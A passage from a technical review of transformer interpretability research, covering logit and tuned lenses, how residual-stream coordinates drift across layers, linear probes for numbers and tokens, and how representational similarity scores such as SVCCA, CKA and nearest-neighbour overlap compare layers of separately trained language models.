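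The lens also systematically favours some tokens. Belrose and colleagues averaged its probabilities for each token over many texts and compared them with the averages of the model's final output. In GPT-Neo-2.7B the KL divergence between the two was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By comparison, the divergence between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B was 0.0068 bits.

One reason for the failure is that the later updates do not average to zero. If the remaining blocks add about (0, 5) to every state, decoding an earlier state without this shift gives a poor prediction even if all the information is there. The other reason is that a feature can lie along different directions at different layers. The tuned lens corrects for both with a matrix C_ℓ and a vector b_ℓ for each layer:

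p_ℓ(y | x) is proportional to exp(Norm(C_ℓ h_ℓ(x) + b_ℓ)·g(y)).

Belrose and colleagues train C_ℓ and b_ℓ to match the model's final distribution rather than the correct next token, and leave the model, including its unembedding, unchanged. In models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens was far less biased than the logit lens, and its predictions had much lower perplexity.

The success of the tuned lens gives a partial version of the constraint. If the tuned lens at layer ℓ reproduced the final representation exactly in two models with equal outputs, the matrix A that relates their final representations would also relate the two lenses' outputs. If the lens matrices C_ℓ and C′_ℓ were also invertible, the two layers would match up to a linear map, a shift and a scale factor for each text. In practice the perplexity of the tuned lens keeps falling from layer to layer, so the fit at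 earlier layers is not exact. C_ℓ can also discard any part of the stream that does not help to predict the output, which leaves that part unconstrained.

Results for more recent models are similar. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* applied the plain logit lens to Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models and found that the predictions began to approach the final ones around the middle of the network. In Llama 3.1 70B, the layers' updates also shrink there and start to point in roughly the same direction as the residual stream. From there on, the stream's coordinates seem close enough to the final layer's for the unembedding to decode them without a learned map.

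### How the coordinates drift

Belrose and colleagues measured the drift in Pythia 12B by computing the covariance matrix of each layer's hidden states, which describes how much the states vary in each direction. They treated each matrix as one long vector and used the cosine between two layers' vectors as the similarity of the layers. For example, if one layer has variances of 4 and 1 along two uncorrelated axes, and another has variances of 1 and 4 along the same axes, their similarity is 8/17, or about 0.47.

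Two entries with very large variance appear at layer 4 and dominate the comparison between layers. Like the massive activations in other models, they outweigh all the other entries. Without them, similarity falls smoothly as the distance between layers increases. The final layer's covariance often differs sharply from that of the layers before it.

The covariance can change either because old information moves to new directions or because blocks add new information while the old stays in place. Moving a tuned lens from one layer to another is a better test of whether the coordinates change. Belrose and colleagues found that a lens trained at one layer usually worked at nearby layers with a modest loss. The loss was larger where the covariances were less similar (a rank correlation of −0.78), and larger when they moved a lens from a layer with the two outlier entries to one without them than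 the other way.

Deleting layers also shows that neighbouring layers share most of their coordinates. Belrose and colleagues removed each of the 32 blocks of Pythia 6.9B in turn, passing its input directly to the next block. Removing the first block did serious damage, but removing any other block barely raised the perplexity. If every block needed its input in coordinates that the previous block had just created, removing any block would have made the later ones fail.

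"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" also searched layer 18 of Pythia 410M for perpendicular directions with the largest effect on the tuned lens. Each direction was then removed by setting the stream's component along it to its average. The effects of these removals on the lens and on the model's own output had a rank correlation of 0.89. Removing even the least influential of these directions changed the output by at least 0.002 bits. The spare-direction construction gives two models different middle layers but equal outputs, and it works only if there is a direction that later blocks ignore or erase completely. The experiment found no such direction at this layer, but it searched for influential directions rather than ignored ones, and the model is small.

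*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* suggests that layers differ more when they are further apart. In Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 blocks, the two strongest output directions of the map from the input to each layer only begin to shift towards those of the last layer at layer 11.

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, found that individual entries of the residual stream are also strongly continuous across layers, although nothing in the basic architecture makes single entries special. They found that the stream's activations change faster and become denser with depth.

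### One probe for many layers

Numbers are an example of information that stays in place across layers. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) studies models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families, in which each number from 0 to 999 is a single token. The models represent a number by a set of waves, each with its own period, so that along some directions the vector's component rises and falls as the number increases.

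Štefánik and colleagues built a probe with this structure. For a hidden vector h, it gives each number n the score

s(n) = Σ a_j sin(φ_j + ω_j n) (w_j·h), with the sum over the waves j,

and selects the number with the highest score. Training sets the size a_j, phase φ_j and frequency ω_j of each wave, and the direction w_j along which the probe reads it. They tested the probe on numbers in ordinary text, such as recipes, medical codes and maths problems, and kept 100 numbers out of training. A probe fitted to one layer usually recovered more than 90% of the numbers. Most of the weak results came from the first and last layers.

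The probes also worked at layers they had not been trained on. In Llama 3.2 1B, a probe fitted at one middle layer was accurate at both nearby and distant layers, except the first and last. When Štefánik and colleagues trained a probe on all layers but one, its accuracy on the held-out layer was close to 100% for every intermediate layer of six models.

The sum of the updates explains how this can happen. For any layers ℓ < m,

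w_j·h_m = w_j·h_ℓ + w_j·(u_(ℓ+1) + … + u_m).

If the blocks in between write little along w_j, that component changes little and the probe continues to work. Štefánik and colleagues likewise attribute the preservation of the representation across layers mainly to the residual stream's skip connections. When they probed the parts of each block in Llama 3.2 1B, the wave pattern was largely disrupted in the attention layer's output, and the MLP restored much of it.

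However, the early blocks must rewrite the number's embedding before the stream carries it forward, because the probes fail to transfer between the first layer and the middle ones. In the middle layers, a few waves hold all the information about the number, but in the first and last layers it is spread over many. A probe trained on many layers at once can also select the directions that change least, so its success does not show that the rest of the vector is equally stable.

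The study also found that when a number spans several tokens, the vector at its last token contains information about the earlier ones. For Llama 3.2 1B, the wave probe recovered the previous number token with 99% accuracy, while the tuned lens recovered at most half of the earlier tokens and none from more than two tokens back. The information is in the stream in a form that contributes little to the next prediction, so a constraint based on the tuned lens would not cover it.

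### Recognising the input token

The identity of the input token can also usually be recovered from the last layer of BERT, which normalises the stream after each addition. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained a linear map at each of BERT's 12 layers to turn hidden vectors back into input embeddings. For each mapped vector, they found the closest embedding among the tokens of the same input, which averaged 58 tokens. At the last layer, this identified the correct token 93% of the time, against less than 2% by chance. Without a learned map, the hidden vectors stayed close to their input embeddings up to layer 4, and the recovery rate then fell steadily.

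Gradients give a different measure of how much of the token remains. Brunner and colleagues used them to calculate each input embedding's share of a hidden vector's total response to small changes in the inputs. The median share of a token's own embedding was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, another token had the largest share in 30% of cases. A token can therefore remain recognisable even when most of the influence on its vector comes from the context.

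Each map was also applied to layers other than the one it was trained on. The map trained at layer 1 recovered fewer than 70% of the tokens at layers 11 and 12. The map trained at layer 12 recovered 94% at that layer, and its accuracy rose almost steadily as it was applied to earlier layers. The layer 1 map probably relied partly on directions that later blocks overwrite, while the layer 12 map could use only information that had survived all 12 blocks, which was already present at the earlier layers. The stream thus keeps some information about the token in a stable form, while other directions change with depth.

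The last layer also differs in BERT, where maps trained at layer 11 did much worse at layer 12. Brunner and colleagues attribute this to one of BERT's training tasks, predicting whether one sentence follows another. That task cannot explain the similar breaks in the number representations of Llama, OLMo and Phi or in Pythia's covariance, because none of these models trains on it. For the number representations, Štefánik and colleagues suggest the more general cause that the training loss acts directly on the last layer and rewards vectors that keep the possible next tokens far apart, which may favour spreading a number over many features. The loss does not act directly on the middle layers, so they can keep a compact form. On this account, the output theorem fixes the coordinates that the last blocks prepare for the unembedding, but it does not describe the change from the more stable coordinates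 of the middle layers to these.

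## Do separately trained models match more closely at the last layer than before it?

Two separately trained models can go through the same sequence of changes even if each changes its coordinates from layer to layer. Researchers check this by running the same texts through both models and scoring how similar their vectors are at each layer. How the score varies with depth depends on what makes the models alike.

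If the output layer makes separately trained models alike and the residual stream carries this similarity to earlier layers, the similarity score should be highest at the last layer and fall with distance from it. In GPT-2 XL, the small size of the blocks' updates guarantees a match only as far back as two to five blocks before the end, so similarity from this source alone could disappear in layers not much earlier than that.

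Shared inputs can also make models similar, even untrained ones. In any model without position vectors, two texts that end in the same token start with the same vector at that token. Random vectors for different tokens are nearly perpendicular, so two untrained models group texts by their last token in the same way. The similarity between models should be highest near the input and fall as the blocks mix in context.

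Finally, models trained on similar data may compute the same intermediate features, such as the language or topic of a text, because these help with prediction. This can make their representations highly similar at any depth.

| Source of the similarity | Near the input | In the middle | At the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output, through the stream | Lowest | Rises towards the end | Highest |
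| Same input tokens | Highest | Falls | Lowest |
| Same structure in the data | Can be high | Can be high | Can be high |

All three sources can contribute at once, so a profile can be evidence against one of them but can rarely show that only one is contributing.

### Four sizes of GPT-2

Roeder and colleagues found that the last hidden layer, just before the unembedding, was much more correlated between GPT-2 models than three earlier layers were. They ran about 2,000 sentences through the four public GPT-2 models, which range from 12 to 48 blocks and from 768 to 1,600 entries per vector, and collected the vectors at every token from these four layers. They then scored each of the six pairs of models with SVCCA, which reduces each set of vectors to its directions of largest variance, finds the linear combinations that correlate best between the two sets, and averages the correlations. They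 kept 16, 64, 256 or 768 directions.

The result agrees with the linear theorem, which covers only the last layer. It offers little support for a constraint on earlier layers, because a strong constraint would have kept their scores close to the last layer's. With only three earlier layers, we also can't tell whether similarity falls gradually moving back from the last layer, as we would expect from the residual stream, or drops suddenly within the last few blocks.

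Part of the gap could come from the models' different depths. The last layers of two models correspond to each other, but the earlier layers have no obvious pairing. For example, three blocks before the end is 75% of the way through the smallest model and 94% of the way through the largest. If the comparison pairs layers with different functions, the scores for earlier layers will be too low. The paper doesn't state which layers it compares, leaving that to its accompanying code.

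The models' widths differ, so no pair can meet the theorem's condition if each model uses its full width. Larger GPT-2 models also predict better. A second run of each size would have shown how much of the gap is due to size, but the comparison includes only one.

Normalisation may add to the gap too, if the earlier vectors came from the raw stream, whose length varies from token to token.

SVCCA can also miss a perfect linear relation. Suppose one model's vectors have a variance of 4 along one direction and 1 along another, and a second model has the same vectors with the second direction stretched tenfold, so its variances are 4 and 100. If SVCCA keeps only one direction per model, it takes the first from one model and the second from the other. The score is then 0 if those directions are uncorrelated, although it would be 1 if SVCCA kept both. Keeping 768 directions avoids this problem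 only for the smallest GPT-2.

### Separate runs of one architecture

Models that differ only in seed have the same width and depth, so each layer in one can be compared with the same layer in another. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) studied five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds. They computed the correlation between the activations of every MLP neuron in one model and every MLP neuron in another over 100 million tokens. Only 1% to 5% of neurons were universal, meaning that they had counterparts that consistently activated on the same inputs.

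Most neurons in GPT-2 models trained from different seeds have no match in the other models. These neurons are not entries of the residual stream. The theorems that match tanh networks neuron by neuron don't apply here, because they require the networks to compute the same function, and these GPT-2 models don't. The layers could still contain the same information, spread over different combinations of neurons.

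A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), tracked five GPT-2 models during training. Universal neurons appeared early and became steadily more common, especially in deeper layers, and over 80% of them were still universal at later checkpoints. We would expect more matches near the end if the output made the models alike. However, removing the first layer's universal neurons had a disproportionate effect on the output distribution, so a neuron's influence on the output doesn't depend only on its distance from the end. Some early neurons may come out alike across models because the output depends on them.

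The Pythia models allow a larger comparison. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine new models at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. With the existing models, that makes ten runs per size. The seed determined the starting weights and how the training code shuffled documents and packed them into sequences.

The outputs of these runs differed substantially. On multiple-choice questions, agreement between runs settled at a Cohen's κ of about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. If the questions have four options and each model spreads its answers evenly, two runs gave the same answer on about 62% of questions. κ is a crude measure of how far the distributions differ, because two models with almost the same probabilities can choose different answers. Still, the exact theorem implies nothing definite about pairs of runs like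 these, even at the last layer, where Nelson and colleagues found an imperfect linear fit for two runs of Pythia-160M.

Van der Wal and colleagues also trained linear probes for seven linguistic tasks, such as identifying parts of speech, and concluded that the runs' representations remain similar. Each probe takes a learned weighted sum of all the layers as input, so the results don't show which layers are similar. Each run also has its own probe, so two runs can score equally without a linear map relating their vectors. The paper reports angles of about 20 degrees between probes, but these compare neighbouring checkpoints of the same run.

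The released models would allow a better test. The ten runs at each size give 45 pairs with the same architecture, and every layer is available. One could compare each pair layer by layer and check whether pairs with closer output distributions also have closer middle layers.

### Different models at corresponding depths

The most detailed layer-by-layer comparison uses models that differ in more than their seed. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared 24 open-weight models of 1 to 70 billion parameters from five companies. They ran 2,048 web texts through each model and took the vector at the last token after every block. For each text, they found the 10 other texts with the closest vectors in one layer, by cosine similarity, and counted how many were also among the closest 10 in a layer of another model. The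 score is the average fraction of neighbours the two layers share, which would be about 0.5% for unrelated layers.

For a text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of their ten nearest neighbours. Layer 30 of the Llama model and layer 40 of the Gemma model shared six. But layers 10 and 30 of the Llama model shared none for this text.

This pattern held for every pair of models, with higher average scores between layers at similar relative depths than between other layers. A test that resampled blocks of the score matrices to account for the similarity of adjacent layers gave p ≤ 0.005 for each pair. Matching layers were not always at proportional depths. The early layers of Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 transformer blocks, matched those of Mistral-7B, which has 32, almost one to one, while many middle layers of the larger model corresponded to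 a few in the smaller one.

Wolfram and Schein matched each layer of one model with the most similar layer of the other. The similarity score of the best match was nearly the same for early, middle and late layers. This is evidence that the similarity doesn't come only from the output, since the score should then rise towards the last layer, or only from shared input tokens, since it should then fall. Wolfram and Schein cite a 2020 study by Wu and colleagues in which the early layers of older language models were more alike than the late ones, which is the opposite of the trend in the GPT-2 comparison.

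It is unclear why the profile is flat here when the last layer stood out in GPT-2. Wolfram and Schein searched for the best-matching layer, which avoids having to pair up layers from models with different depths. They also used a score based on neighbours, whereas SVCCA measures linear relations. Either difference could explain the disagreement, as could their use of much larger and newer models. The 24 models are also not fully independent, since four of them appear in both a base version and an instruction-tuned version (further trained to follow instructions).

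The profile also depends on the texts. When Wolfram and Schein used strings of 100 random characters, the early and late layers of different models agreed with one another, but the middle layers did not. The early and late layers mostly grouped the strings by their last few characters. If similarity near the output forced the middle layers to be similar, they would have agreed too. However, models can share neighbours in their late layers without having equal output probabilities, and random strings are unlike the text the models learned from. The result therefore shows only that the middle layers can differ when the early and late layers are similar by this score.

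Instruction tuning gives some evidence that the output affects the late layers. The base and tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B had similar vectors at every depth on web text. On prompts that test instruction-following, where tuning is meant to change the model's answers, the later layers were much less similar. The early layers may have stayed similar because tuning started from the base model's weights and changed them little.

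### How much depends on the score

A linear fit, a rotation and a neuron match can give different answers for the same two models. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), is a common alternative to SVCCA. If the rows of X and Y are the two models' vectors for the same texts, with the average vector subtracted, then

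CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. As *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) explains, CKA doesn't change if one model's vectors undergo a rotation or one common change of scale, but it can change under other linear maps.

The table shows four scores for simple cases. In the first two rows, the first model's vectors have two uncorrelated entries with variances 4 and 1. In the last row, they have a single entry that takes the values 0, 1 and 3, and the second model replaces each value h with h + h³, as in the cubic example.

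| Difference in the second model | SVCCA with all directions | CKA | Nearest neighbours | Correlation of each entry with its best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second entry stretched tenfold | 1 | 0.28 | Can change | 1 and 1 |
| Rotation by 45 degrees | 1 | 1 | Same | 0.89 and 0.45 |
| Cubic map | 0.96 | 0.93 | Same | 0.96 |

The stretch changes neighbours because it changes distances. The point (0, 1) is closer to (0, 0) than (2, 0) is, but the stretch moves it to (0, 10), which is farther away. The nonlinear cubic map keeps the same nearest neighbours for these three values. Shared neighbours are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a linear relation.

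The linear theorem allows the two models' representations to differ by any invertible matrix, so it guarantees a perfect score only for SVCCA, and only if SVCCA keeps every direction. At the last layer, final normalisation usually limits that matrix to nearly a rotation, apart from the gains, so CKA and nearest-neighbour scores should also be high if the models' outputs are equal. No theorem predicts which scores should be high at a middle layer.

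Scores also depend on the size of the models. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that SVCCA, CKA and similar scores are above zero even for unrelated vectors, and that this baseline rises with the width of the vectors relative to the number of inputs. For two unrelated sets of random vectors, the average squared correlation that SVCCA finds is about the number of directions divided by the number of inputs. With 768 directions and 2,000 independent inputs, this is 0.38, or a correlation of about 0.62. With 40,000 inputs, the correlation is about 0.14. The GPT-2 comparison used a vector for every token in about 2,000 sentences, so its baseline was probably closer to 0.14, although tokens in the same sentence are not independent.

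Searching for the best-matching pair of layers raises the baseline further, because the largest of many chance scores is larger than a typical one. Deeper models have more pairs to search, so they can look more alike even if they are unrelated.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with one method. They shuffle one model's inputs 200 times, so that its vectors no longer correspond to the other model's, and recompute the score each time. They then take the value τ that about 95% of the shuffled scores do not exceed. The calibrated score is (s − τ)/(s_max − τ), or zero if this is negative, where s is the original score and s_max is its highest possible value. For example, a score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if τ is 0.5 and the maximum is 1. If the analysis searches over layers, they repeat the whole search for each shuffle.

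Gröger and colleagues applied their calibration to the platonic representation hypothesis, proposed by Huh and colleagues in 2024, which states that models' representations become more alike as the models grow, even between image and text models. They compared 204 pairs of a language model and an image model on 1,024 captioned images. Calibration lowered the correlation between a language model's capability ranking and its CKA score from 0.86 to 0.45. For a score that allows only rotations and changes of scale, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, and the trend for SVCCA disappeared. For the score based on shared neighbours, the correlation stayed at about 0.85. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

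They compared language models with image models, so their findings do not establish what happens between two language models. The findings do make it risky to compare raw scores from models of different widths. Comparing layers within one pair of models is safer, because each model's width stays the same from layer to layer. But the baseline for CKA also depends on how evenly the variance is spread over directions, which changes with depth, so each layer still needs its own calibration. Wolfram and Schein's search for the best layer does little harm, because their baseline of 0.5% is far below the scores they report.

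### Why a linear fit in the middle does not identify the cause

If researchers fit a matrix from layer 20 of one model to layer 20 of another, it may work well even if the layers don't match. When there are no more texts than entries in the vector, some matrix will fit almost any data exactly. Researchers therefore have to test whether the matrix predicts vectors for texts they didn't use to fit it.

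Even if a fit passes this test, the output may not have caused it, because both vectors are computed from the same text. If both models linearly represent the text's language and last token at that layer, a matrix can map these features from one model to the other, even if the models make different predictions. The stream also carries features forward, so a match at one layer can persist to later ones without any influence from the output.

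Image and language models can have similar representations without sharing an output. Some of the image models in Gröger and colleagues' comparison learned from images alone and have no next-token probabilities to which a theorem could apply, yet their neighbours overlap with those of language models. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists shared representations among the regularities that a theory of deep learning should explain.

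### A theory based on the structure of the data

*A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derives similar inner representations from the data. The researchers generate sentences from a tree of hidden symbols. In their main setting, the top symbol expands into two symbols, each of which expands into two more, and so on for four levels, which gives 16 tokens. They construct two artificial languages that share the rules for the upper levels but have different symbols and rules at the lower levels. A sentence and its translation share the upper part of the tree, which represents the meaning.

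For this data, an algorithm called belief propagation gives the best possible next-token predictions. It works up the tree, using the observed tokens to estimate the hidden symbols above them, and then works down to the next token. Doshi and colleagues construct a theoretical seven-layer network that performs one step of the algorithm in each layer. Its early layers estimate language-specific symbols, its middle layers estimate shared ones, and its last layers estimate language-specific ones again. Representations of a sentence and its translation should therefore be most similar in the middle layers.

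Eight-layer transformers trained on sentences from both languages had this profile, as did the language model OLMo-3-7B on English and Polish sentences. The theory also reproduced the effects of making the languages more alike and of giving the model more data. Doshi and colleagues measured similarity by how well the nearest neighbours in one set of vectors match those in the other, so these results do not require the two sets to be linearly related.

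Two transformers trained separately, one on each language, were again most similar in their middle layers. This similarity could come from the upper levels of the tree, which both models need for good predictions. It cannot come from equal outputs, because the two languages use different tokens and the models therefore have no common output distribution.

Translations have different words at both ends of the network, which by itself lowers the similarity there, and their match inside one multilingual model may also depend on weights that both languages share. If two separate models instead did belief propagation on the same sentences, in the same order, their layers should match at every depth. The theory therefore doesn't predict a peak in the middle for two English models on English text. It is compatible with the flat profile that Wolfram and Schein found, and in the theory, too, adding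 layers only stretches the profile. When Wolfram and Schein gave one model English texts and another the German translations, the similarity was lower than for a single language, but layers at corresponding depths still matched weakly.

Doshi and colleagues also describe a shorter algorithm for these sentences. It works up the tree in the same way but goes down in a single final step, so it takes five steps instead of seven. Both algorithms make the best possible prediction and therefore give the same probabilities, but the longer one computes intermediate results that the shorter one skips. Which algorithm the trained transformers resembled depended on the amount of data and on how often the training sentences mixed the two languages. Transformers with equal outputs could therefore contain different intermediate results in their layers, depending on how they were trained. This evidence comes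 from small transformers on artificial sentences, and their outputs only approach the optimum.

Similarity between two models' residual streams can understate or overstate the similarity of their computations. Each layer's state keeps language-specific information from earlier layers that later layers need. Doshi and colleagues removed the part of each layer's state that a linear map could predict from the previous layer. At most layers of Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B, the remainders were more similar between English and Romanian or Polish than the raw states were. When two models read the same text, the inherited part may instead make their states look more similar, because both streams carry information about the same tokens. A profile of the remainders, or of the updates u_ℓ, would be a better test than a profile of the states of whether two models compute the same things at the same depth.
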